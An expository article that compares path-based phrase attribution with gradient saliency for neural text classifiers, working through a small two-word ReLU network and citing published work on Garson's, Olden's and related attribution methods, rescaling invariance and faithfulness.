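# Path-based phrase attribution in neural text classifiers, compared with gradient saliency

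## How a neural text classifier scores a text

A neural text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or pick out the hospital notes of patients who have a given condition. The program turns words into numbers, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic units, and produces one score for each class. Every step can be inspected, but a working classifier has far too many units for anyone to work out the reason for a decision from the arithmetic alone. Attribution methods are meant to recover part of that reason by giving each word or phrase a number for its share in the result. Path-based attribution follows the connections from a word to a class score, multiplies quantities along each route and adds up the products. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the score with respect to the word and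 uses its size. The two calculations use mostly the same quantities. "Path-based influence score" has no single agreed formula, and variants can give the same word different numbers.

Research on clinical notes shows why people want to know which phrases led to a classifier's decision. Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, trained classifiers to find medical conditions in discharge summaries. They argue that clinicians must understand how such a system reaches its predictions before they can trust and control it, and they suggest highlighting the relevant phrases to help with chart review and billing codes. Identifying the phrases can also reveal a fragile prediction. In *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records*, a classifier for cancer progression gave one patient's record a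 probability above 0.99. Removing an early occurrence of the word "progression" lowered the probability to below 0.01. For another patient, removing the first two occurrences lowered it from 0.99 to 0.08, although four later ones remained. A doctor could not have learned from the probability alone that the prediction depended so heavily on one word and its position in the record.

### From words to class scores

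A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. The embeddings are stored in a table called the embedding matrix, with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. In the textbook chapter *Neural Networks*, the text "dessert was great" becomes the row numbers 3, 9824 and 226, and the classifier looks up those rows. Related words tend to have similar embeddings, which helps the classifier handle words that are missing from the training texts. Tixier (2017), in *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP*, gives the example of a model that has seen "president" in training but never "Obama". Because the two embeddings are close, much of what the model learned about "president" also applies to "Obama".

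The classifier then has to combine the embeddings of a whole text. Averaging them takes little computation but discards word order, so "John is quicker than Mary" and "Mary is quicker than John" get the same representation, as Tixier points out. Concatenating the embeddings keeps the order but makes the network larger.

The hidden units come next, and are called hidden because they lie between the input and the output. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a unit as a weighted sum followed by a fixed function. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. In their example, the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the bias is 0.5, for a total of 0.87. Each weight belongs to one connection, or edge, between two units, so it is called an edge weight. Training sets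 the edge weights and biases, which then stay the same for every text, while a hidden unit's output, called its hidden value or activation, changes from text to text. Attribution formulas differ largely in which of these quantities they multiply together.

The fixed function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A total of 0.87 stays 0.87, while −0.87 becomes 0. For any given text, a ReLU unit is either on, with a gate of 1, or off, with a gate of 0.

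This switch makes attribution hard. Jurafsky and Martin show that without some non-linear function, stacked layers are equivalent to a single layer. Each number in the input would then have one fixed weight on the class score, whatever the rest of the text contained, and an explanation could just be that weight times the number. With ReLU, the effect of one input can depend on another. Their standard example is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. A single unit that separates its two outputs with a straight line cannot compute this function. It can be computed with two hidden units, A = ReLU(x + y) and B = ReLU(x + y − 1), and the output A − 2B. Changing y from 0 to 1 raises the output if x is 0 and lowers it if x is 1.

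The last layer computes a weighted sum for each class, this time without ReLU. These sums are the class scores, or logits, and can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities of about 0.055, 0.090, 0.0067, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010.

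Because of that division, every probability depends on every score, and a class can lose probability only because another class's score rose. Explanations therefore often start from the class score instead of the probability. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) used class scores in *What is relevant in a text document?* to trace the predicted topics of newsgroup posts back to individual words.

### A network with two words

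The formulas can be compared on a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is the text "not good". Each embedding is a single number, 1 for "not" and 2 for "good", and each word has its own edges to two hidden units. The network has no biases.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | ReLU(1 × 1 + 1 × 2) | 3 |
| Hidden unit 2 | ReLU(3 × 1 − 1 × 2) | 1 |
| Positive class score | 1 × 3 − 2 × 1 | 1 |

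This calculation from the words to the score is called a forward pass. Both hidden units have positive totals, so both gates are 1. If the negative class always has a score of 0, softmax turns the positive score of 1 into a probability of about 0.73. The network classifies "not good" as positive, which most readers would call a mistake.

If a missing word has an embedding of 0, forward passes on shorter texts show how the words interact. For "good" alone, unit 1 has the value 2 and the total in unit 2 is −2, so unit 2's gate closes and the class score is 2. For "not" alone, the hidden values are 1 and 3 and the score is 1 − 6 = −5. An empty text scores 0. Adding "good" to the empty text therefore raises the score by 2, but adding it to a text that already contains "not" raises the score by 6, from −5 to 1, even though the edge weights are the same in both cases. Any method that gives "good"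 a single number therefore depends, explicitly or implicitly, on a choice of which texts to compare.

Practical classifiers are larger and usually built differently. *Neural Networks* presents the plain feedforward network, in which numbers move only from one layer to the next, as a teaching device and transformers such as BERT as the kind of model for real applications. Simpler designs are still used. *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes* tests convolutional networks, which score short windows of words, on the records of 1,538 patients with diagnosis codes for intentional self-harm and 3,012 matched patients without them. All these designs still use weighted sums and non-linear functions, so the same terms apply to them.

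### What a derivative measures

A forward pass gives the score for one text. A derivative measures how fast the score would change if one of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. *Neural Networks* works through the function L = c(a + 2b) with a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2, which gives L = −10. The derivative with respect to b is −4, so raising b from 1 to 1.1 changes L by −0.4, to −10.4. The derivative with respect to a is −2, so at this point L is twice as sensitive to b as to a.

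In a network, the input affects the score only through the units in between, so its effect is calculated with the chain rule. If b affects d, d affects e, and e affects L, the derivative of L with respect to b is the product of the derivatives for the three steps. In the example these are 2, 1 and −2, which gives the −4. For a weighted sum, the derivative along an edge is the edge weight. For a ReLU, it is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, the same number as the gate. (The derivative is undefined when the total is exactly zero, and the chapter follows the convention of using 1.) Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one sweep from the output back to the input.

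Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights to work out how to adjust them. Explaining a prediction uses derivatives with respect to the embeddings and keeps the weights fixed. Tixier describes the result as identifying the words that need the least change to change the class score the most. These derivatives describe the effect of small changes to the current embeddings, but deleting a word is a large change that may open or close a gate. In the two-word network, deleting "not" closes the gate of unit 2.

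### Attribution and completeness

An attribution divides one prediction among the parts of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as a list of signed contributions, one per input feature. They distinguish it from interpretability, which they treat as a property of the whole model, and from causal analysis, because most attribution methods do not measure how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature in the world.

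Most of the methods they survey aim for completeness, the property that the contributions add up to the class score, or to the difference between that score and the score of some reference input, the baseline. In symbols, with f for the class score, x for the input, x′ for the baseline and φᵢ for the contribution of feature i:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

For "not good", with the empty text as the baseline, the right-hand side of the equation is 1 − 0 = 1. Completeness requires the two words' contributions to add up to 1 but doesn't determine how that total is divided between them. Contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 would satisfy the equation, and so would −2 and 3.

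Sarpong and Commey give an example in which two complete attributions disagree, though neither contains an error. They apply Integrated Gradients to the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). This method averages each feature's derivative along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved. From the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives one half. From the baseline (1, 0), where x₁ already has its final value, x₂ receives all the credit. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, so an attribution reported without its formula and baseline is hard to interpret.

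Completeness is also the main conceptual difference between dividing up a score and measuring its sensitivity. Arras and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that detects cars in images. Derivatives show what would make a picture of a car look more or less like a car to the classifier, whereas a decomposition of the score shows what makes the classifier detect a car at all. Similarly, a word can account for much of a text's score even when the score is not very sensitive to it, or the reverse.

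The explanations discussed so far are local, meaning that each concerns a single prediction. A global explanation describes how the model works independently of any particular input. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) counted 46 local explanations and four global ones among its 50 papers. Researchers often describe a class by combining word scores from many texts. For example, *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Comorbid Depression, Anxiety, and Substance Use Disorder* averages word contributions over Korean counselling dialogues and lists the top ten words for each class, with "depressed" and "struggling" high on the list for depression. Such a list describes a tendency across dialogues, but it cannot explain why the classifier assigned a particular dialogue to that class, since the dialogue may contain none of the ten words.

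### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Researchers had often conflated the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasons. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

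Showing that explanations help people do their jobs is also not enough to establish that they reflect how the classifier made its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and discount the others, and their decisions would improve even though the highlighted words played no special part in any prediction.

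They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human approval or agreement with the words annotators have marked as the right evidence. For example, an annotator would mark "not" as the reason "not good" is negative, but the two-word network scored the text as positive, so a faithful explanation has to account for that positive score.

Tests of faithfulness are indirect because there is no record of the model's true reasons to check an explanation against. A deletion test, for example, removes the words an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume the parts of a text contribute independently of one another, though they do not endorse this assumption. It fails for "good", which contributes 2 or 6 depending on the word next to it.

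They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and anyone who looks hard enough will always find some input on which it departs from the model. They think it is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. Six years later there was still no agreed way to answer that question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks or models.

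## Adding up the paths from a word to a class

In the two-word network, four paths lead from the words to the positive class score. "Not" and "good" each have one path through hidden unit 1 and one through hidden unit 2. Each path has one edge into a hidden unit and one edge out of it. A word's score is the sum over the paths that start at it. Variants of path-based attribution multiply different quantities along a path, either the edge weights alone, the weights and the gates, or the weights and the hidden values. Some also multiply by the input value.

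### Other meanings of "path" and "influence"

Researchers also use "path" for a route through the space of possible inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define a "path method" this way in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method starts from a baseline, which for text can be an embedding of zeros, and gradually changes it into the actual input. At each step, it multiplies the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature by the small change in that feature, then adds up these products along the path. Integrated Gradients is the path method that follows a straight line from the baseline to the input.

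The attributions depend on the route. If "good" is added to the empty text first, the class score rises from 0 to 2, then falls to 1 when "not" is added, so "good" receives 2 and "not" receives −1. If "not" is added first, it receives −5 and "good" receives 6. The straight line also gives −5 and 6, because both gates stay open throughout. Every route satisfies completeness, since each pair of attributions adds up to 1, the total change in the score.

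Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight-line path because, they said, no other path method always gives equal credit to two inputs with identical roles and values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and they give four new sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients. Other paths are still used, and according to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), they all preserve completeness but may treat symmetrical inputs differently.

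Influence functions are a separate subject because they attribute a prediction to training data, not to the words of the text. They estimate how a model's prediction would change if one of its training examples had been given more or less weight. From here on, a path is a chain of connected units inside the network.

### From Garson's shares to Olden's connection weights

The first formulas of this type came from researchers who had a small network with a few named inputs and wanted to know which inputs mattered. In 1991 Garson published one in the magazine *AI Expert*. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, give it for a network with one hidden layer. Let wⱼᵢ be the edge weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ the edge weight from hidden unit j to the output:

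Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| × |wⱼᵢ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ|

share of input i = Gᵢ / Σₖ Gₖ

The method divides the size of each hidden unit's outgoing weight among the inputs, in proportion to the size of each input's weight into that unit. In the two-word network, it divides unit 1's outgoing weight of 1 evenly between the words. It divides unit 2's outgoing weight, which has size 2, three to one in favor of "not". "Not" therefore gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and "good" gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, or shares of 67% and 33%. Because the method uses absolute values, the shares don't show whether a word counts for or against the positive class.

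Later authors disagree on the formula. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* gives the version above. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes, 2021) and *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) put the outgoing weight in both the numerator and the denominator of each unit's fraction, where it cancels. The shares then become 62.5% and 37.5%, and a hidden unit with almost no effect on the output counts as much as any other. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* describes the missing outgoing weight as a defect in Garson's original method that a modified version fixed. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes could not obtain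 the 1991 article and took their formula from later papers. The method is still used, for example in *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality*.

The connection weights method keeps the signs and leaves out the normalisation:

Oᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ × vⱼ

This gives "not" 1 × 1 + 3 × (−2) = −5 and "good" 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−2) = 3. Two paths with opposite signs can cancel, which is impossible in Garson's formula. The method is usually named after Olden, and R Documentation's *olden {NeuralNetTools}*, the manual page for a software version, cites papers by Olden and co-authors from 2002 and 2004. The signed sum is older, since Mak and Blanning had already credited Yoon and colleagues with a measure that divides the same sum by a total over all the inputs.

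Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested the method on simulated data in which they had set the importance of each variable. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's method did worst, although ecologists used it most. The experiment is good evidence that signs matter. However, it tested whether a formula recovers the importance of variables across a whole dataset, which is a different task from explaining the score of one text.

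Olden's formula is exact for a network with no non-linear functions. Mendez and colleagues show that the sums of products in such a network are the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression. They also applied the formula to networks with logistic hidden units, which use an S-shaped function to map each total to a value between 0 and 1, and found that it identified metabolites similar to those found by a standard linear method. This agreement is reassuring, but it does not show that the formula captures what the non-linear units add.

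Mak and Blanning had objected in 1998 that both Garson's and Yoon's measures ignore the slope of the hidden unit's own function, which the signal passes through between the incoming edge and the outgoing one. They averaged each logistic unit's slope over the training examples and multiplied it into every path through the unit. They tested this on a network that predicted whether a company should launch a new product, using seven variables and the judgements of 36 MBA students. All three measures ranked the firm's market position first. The two signed measures ranked the cost of market development second, while Garson's ranked the firm's financial strength second. Logistic regression, discriminant analysis and a decision-tree method all ranked expected demand growth first. Because the true ranking is unknown, the comparison shows only how much the ranking depends on the method.

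The missing step matters more with ReLU units. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes applied both formulas to a network with 55 ReLU units that forecast radon levels in an underground laboratory from the previous 12 weekly values. Both formulas ranked the most recent week first, and Olden's importance scores fell more steeply for earlier weeks. Neither formula accounts for which units were on for a given forecast. In *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, Song and Li (2019) argue that products of weights are unlikely to work well in deeper networks because a unit's outgoing weights don't indicate its importance when the unit is inactive. The two-word network has the same problem with only one hidden layer. For the text "good" alone, unit 2 is off and passes on nothing, but the path through it supplies 2 of the 3 points that Olden's formula gives to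 "good".

Weight products can still serve as upper limits on the size of derivatives. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, extended Garson's idea to deep networks by multiplying the absolute values of all the weight matrices above a hidden unit. They prove that the result is at least as large as the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to that unit. In the two-word network, the same calculation starting from the words gives 7 for "not" and 3 for "good". The actual derivatives for "not good" are −5 and 3.

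### The exact expansion of a ReLU network

With g for a unit's gate, ReLU(z) = g × z. This small change of notation makes an exact path formula possible. In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden value of unit j is gⱼ × (Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ), where xᵢ is an input value and bⱼ the unit's bias. Put that expression into the weighted sum for the class score, multiply out the brackets, and write c for the bias of the class score:

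class score = Σᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ gⱼ wⱼᵢ xᵢ + Σⱼ vⱼ gⱼ bⱼ + c

The first sum has one term for each path from an input to the class. Each term is the input value times the path's two edge weights and the gate between them. The second sum has one term for each hidden unit, which is the unit's bias times its gate and the weight of its edge to the class.

Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, carry out the same substitution for any number of layers. With a second hidden layer, whose units have incoming weights uₖⱼ, gates gₖ and biases aₖ, the formula becomes:

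class score = Σ vₖ gₖ uₖⱼ gⱼ wⱼᵢ xᵢ + Σ vₖ gₖ uₖⱼ gⱼ bⱼ + Σ vₖ gₖ aₖ + c

Each sum runs over all the units named in its subscripts. A bias in the first hidden layer passes through a gate in both layers, while a bias in the second layer passes through only one gate. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) treat every bias as a separate path that starts at a hidden unit with an input of 1. Their version also covers networks with pooling and skip connections, but not transformer attention.

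The expansion is exact. A single closed gate removes a path, and the remaining terms add up to the class score. But the gates depend on the whole text, so "good" contributes 6 beside "not" and 2 on its own.

Lim and colleagues give a small example in which the biases matter a great deal. Their network has two inputs and two units in the first hidden layer, which compute x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂ − 4. The single unit in the second layer subtracts the second value from the first and adds 2, and the output subtracts 1 from the result. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4, every gate is open and the score is 3. Grouping the terms of the expansion by where they start gives the following totals.

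| Part of the expansion | From x₁ | From x₂ | From biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the unit x₂ − x₁ | −1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Path through the unit x₁ + x₂ − 4 | −1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| Biases of the second layer and output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The inputs' path scores add up to −2 and the biases contribute 5, so a method that reports only the inputs' scores would leave the positive result unexplained. A method could instead divide the biases among the inputs, but the rule it uses to do so can introduce errors.

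Lim and colleagues use the expansion to select paths instead of adding them all up. Their algorithm works down from the top hidden layer. At each layer, it multiplies each unit's hidden value by the weights leading from that unit to the class scores and applies softmax across the classes. It then keeps the units whose result exceeds one divided by the number of classes, up to a set limit. In the example, x₂ − x₁ gets 0.953 and x₁ + x₂ − 4 gets 0.269. With two classes the threshold is 0.5, so only the path through x₂ − x₁ remains. The explanation is −1 for x₁ and 4 for x₂.

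They justify this by arguing that the full sum mixes a path that supports the predicted class with one that opposes it, which makes the explanation inconsistent. The selected path is clearer but can mislead. A small change in x₂ has no effect on the score at this input, because both first-layer units change by the same amount and the changes cancel. The full path sum for x₂ is therefore 0. Setting x₂ to zero closes both first-layer gates and lowers the score by 2, from 3 to 1. The selected path gives x₂ a value of 4, which matches neither result. The algorithm also removes opposing evidence by design, so a consistent explanation does not show that the evidence in the network was consistent.

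Selecting paths did improve the ranking of inputs in experiments. Lim and colleagues tested the image classifier VGG-16 on ten classes of photographs, measuring how its output changed as they inserted or deleted the highest-ranked pixels. Selected paths scored 0.936 on insertion, where higher is better, and 0.179 on deletion, where lower is better. Gradient times input, which here corresponds to using all the active paths, scored 0.883 and 0.215. Integrated Gradients came close on insertion at 0.926 and was slightly better on deletion at 0.176. The experiments used no text, and pixels can be ranked well even if their scores do not add up to a meaningful total.

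### One formula for the variants

All the signed path sums fit one pattern. Arrange the edge weights into each hidden layer as a matrix, with W₁ for the first layer and W₂ for the second, and write w for the row of weights into the chosen class. Between the weight matrices put diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂, which multiply each hidden unit by a number of its own. For a network with two hidden layers:

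path score of input i = xᵢ × [w D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁]ᵢ

A network with one hidden layer needs only w D₁ W₁, and each further hidden layer adds another pair of matrices. A word's embedding usually has many dimensions, so the word's score is the sum over all of them.

If each D is the identity matrix, the formula uses only the edge weights and treats every unit as if it were on. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, similarly describe connection weights as a method that ignores all biases and activation functions. Olden's original method also leaves out xᵢ, so its scores are the same for every text. Koenen and Wright's software offers a second version that multiplies by the input to give scores for a particular text.

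If each D contains the gates, the result is the gated path score, which is the first sum in the exact expansion. The activation-weighted path score uses the hidden values instead, because a unit with a large hidden value seems to have played a larger part in the decision. Mak and Blanning's measure puts each unit's average slope in D and otherwise follows the same pattern, except that its scaling differs and it omits xᵢ.

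### One backward pass instead of a list of paths

Most networks have too many paths to list. A text of ten words with 50-dimensional embeddings gives 500 input numbers. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, every input number has 100 × 100 × 100 paths to each class, so the whole text has 500 million paths to each class. Those 500 million paths use only about 70,000 edges. Another layer of 100 units would multiply the number of paths by 100 but add just 10,000 edges.

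Practical networks have far more paths than this. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) estimate that ResNet18, an image network of modest size, has around 10⁵³ paths. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) describes the same exponential growth in a language model.

One calculation from the output back to the input gives the sum over paths without listing them, because all paths through a given unit have the same possible continuations to the output. It starts with the class's weight on each unit of the last hidden layer and multiplies that weight by the unit's number in D. Then, for each unit in the layer below, it multiplies these results by the weights of the edges connecting that unit to the layer above and adds the products. It repeats both steps until it reaches the input. Koenen and Wright give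 this recursion for connection weights, where D makes no difference.

For "not good" with gates, the calculation starts with 1 for unit 1 and −2 for unit 2. Both gates are 1, so they don't change these values. "Not" then gets 1 × 1 + 3 × (−2) = −5, and "good" gets 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−2) = 3. Multiplying by the input values, 1 for "not" and 2 for "good", gives path scores of −5 and 6.

The backward pass uses each edge once, so its running time grows with the number of edges, not the number of paths. Gonon and colleagues use a similar shortcut in the forward direction to add up the sizes of all the path products in ResNet18, which took 15 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The shortcut cannot provide the separate value of every path. *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (2026) still describes listing all the path products as a problem for large networks and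 offers software for toy ones. Finding which path carried a word's influence requires a search method, such as the selection algorithm of Lim and colleagues.

### Scores for "not good"

The scores below are original calculations on the two-word network, not published results, and so are the rescaled scores further on.

| Variant | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, without the input | −5 | 3 | −2 |
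| Weights only, times the input | −5 | 6 | 1 |
| Gated | −5 | 6 | 1 |
| Activation-weighted | −3 | 10 | 7 |

The gated scores add up to the class score of 1, as they must in a network without biases. They also explain the network's mistake. "Not" lowers the score for the positive class, but "good" raises it by more, partly because it lowers the value of unit 2, which counts against that class.

Multiplying the weights by the input gives the same scores here only because both units are on. For the text "good" alone, this product is still 6, while the gated score is 2, which is the class score for that text.

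The activation-weighted score multiplies each path by the hidden value of its unit, which is 3 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2. "Not" gets 1 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 through unit 1 and 1 × 3 × 1 × (−2) = −6 through unit 2, for a total of −3. "Good" gets 2 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 6 through unit 1 and 2 × (−1) × 1 × (−2) = 4 through unit 2, for a total of 10.

The input values times the incoming weights of unit 1 already add up to its hidden value of 3, so multiplying by the hidden value again squares it. The same happens at unit 2, so the paths sum to 1 × 3² − 2 × 1² = 7, which is not a quantity the network computes.

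The activation-weighted scores therefore grow at the wrong rate. If every embedding in the text doubles, the hidden values, the class score and the gated path scores all double, but the activation-weighted scores become four times as large. With two hidden layers and no biases, they would become eight times as large.

The scores' failure to add up may not matter to someone who only wants to rank words, since a ranking does not depend on the total. Activation-weighted scores also have a more serious defect, which affects both rankings and signs.

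### Rescaling a hidden unit

A ReLU network can compute the same function with different edge weights. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ makes the unit's value λ times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by λ cancels the change, so the network's output stays the same for every input. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states this rule for any hidden unit in a feedforward network. Lebeurrier and colleagues illustrate it with a network of one unit.

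Now apply the rule to unit 1 of the two-word network, with λ = 3.

| Quantity | Original | Unit 1 rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into unit 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Hidden value of unit 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Weight out of unit 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Class score | 1 | 1 |
| Gated scores of "not" and "good" | −5 and 6 | −5 and 6 |
| Activation-weighted scores of "not" and "good" | −3 and 10 | 3 and 22 |

The two networks give every text the same class score, but rescaling changes the activation-weighted score of "not" from −3 to +3, so the word appears as evidence for the positive class instead of against it. Rescaling can also change rankings. If unit 2 has λ = 5 and unit 1 keeps its original weights, "not" scores −27 and "good" scores 26, so "not" overtakes "good" in a ranking by absolute value.

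Rescaling a hidden unit multiplies its incoming weights by a positive number λ and divides its outgoing weights by λ, so the two factors cancel on any path through the unit. The gate stays the same because multiplying a total by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Gonon and colleagues point out that rescaling therefore changes neither the products of weights along paths nor the record of which paths are active. Gated scores depend only on these and the input, so they are also unchanged, as are Olden's connection weights. Activation-weighted path scores do change, because they include the hidden value as an extra factor, which multiplies the score by λ for each rescaled unit on the path.

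Sundararajan and colleagues define implementation invariance as the principle that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should receive identical attributions. They argue that training can produce different weights for the same function depending on the initialization, and that this difference should not change the explanation.

The scale of a unit has no effect on how a trained network classifies any text, even though the network has one particular set of weights. Scale does matter during training, where Lebeurrier and colleagues show that rescaled copies of the same network can learn at very different speeds. An explanation that depends on scale therefore partly reflects how the weights came to have their values.

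Another possible reply is to fix the scale by convention before calculating the scores. Gonon and colleagues, for a different purpose, rescale each hidden unit so that its incoming weights have a total size of 1. This gives every network a single activation-weighted score for each word, but the score depends on how one measures size. If the absolute values of the incoming weights must add up to 1, "not" scores exactly 0. If their squares must add up to 1, it scores about 0.22, and if the largest must be 1, it scores 1. None of these scores is negative, whereas the original was −3.

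Rescaling also changes Garson's shares in the version that keeps the outgoing weight. Rescaling unit 1 by 3 raises the share of "not" from 67% to 71%. The version in which the outgoing weight cancels is unaffected, but only because it leaves out everything after the hidden layer. Tsang and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying absolute weights along whole paths without normalising each unit, and they note that their interaction measure does not depend on the scaling of ReLU units.

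Rescaling by a positive number works for ReLU but not for most other functions. Networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, have a different symmetry with a similar result. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. The unit's hidden value also changes sign, so an activation-weighted path through it has three sign changes instead of two, which reverses the sign of its score.

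Hidden values are still often useful for calculating what each hidden unit contributes to the class score. The calculation uses the unit's hidden value where a word's contribution would use the input value. In the two-word network, unit 1 contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and unit 2 contributes 1 × (−2) = −2, which add up to the class score of 1. After the rescaling, unit 1 contributes 9 × 1/3, which is still 3. Lim and colleagues use hidden values in this way to choose which units to keep. In a deeper network, the calculation starts with one unit's hidden value, follows the edge weights upwards and uses gates at all later units. A path product can therefore include a hidden value only at the unit where the decomposition starts.

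## Gradient saliency and when it equals the path sum

Gradient saliency ranks words by the size of their derivatives. These derivatives are closely related to path scores because the backward pass that adds up gated paths does the same arithmetic as backpropagation.

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applies this idea to sentiment classifiers. It approximates the class score near a given text with a linear function:

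class score ≈ w · e + b

Here e is the list of numbers in the text's embeddings, w is the list of the score's derivatives with respect to those numbers, and b is a constant. The saliency of each number is the absolute value of its derivative. The embeddings had 60 dimensions, so each word had 60 saliency values. For "I hate the movie", the values were high at "hate" in all three classifiers. All three were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time.

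The same paper reports that saliency failed on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simplest of the three networks had high saliency only in the second clause, yet it classified the sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive. The first clause must have decided the result, even though small changes to its words hardly affected the score. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) objects that the method makes too strong an assumption, that the score is a linear combination of the input features.

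### One number for each word

Ranking words requires a single score per word, so the derivatives for a word's embedding dimensions must be combined. Suppose a word has the embedding (2, 1) and the derivatives (3, −4).

| Reduction | Calculation | Word score |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| L2 norm | √(3² + 4²) | 5 |
| Signed sum | 3 − 4 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 × 3 + 1 × (−4) | 2 |

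The L1 and L2 norms are both forms of gradient saliency, but they can rank words differently. A second word with the derivatives (6, 0) would score 6 on both, below the first word on L1 and above it on L2. The signed sum, one of three options in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020), measures the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same small amount. Changing one word into another would rarely shift the embedding that way, so the signed sum is hard to interpret.

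Gradient times input measures the effect of slightly weakening a word's presence, not of moving its embedding in an arbitrary direction. A network can represent each word as a list with a 1 at the word's row in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and multiply that list by the embedding matrix. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) points out that gradient times input is the derivative with respect to that 1.

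The choice between the L2 norm and gradient times input can reverse a conclusion. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) uses several methods to explain BERT's classification of a film review. The word "eastwood" had the highest score in the review on the L2 norm and the lowest on gradient times input. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names would get opposite answers from the two methods.

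Researchers still use several ways to reduce a gradient vector to a single score. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses the L2 norm in a defence against hidden triggers in language models. *GBC* (2026), which measures how strongly one language model's output depends on another's, defines versions with the L1 norm and with gradient times input.

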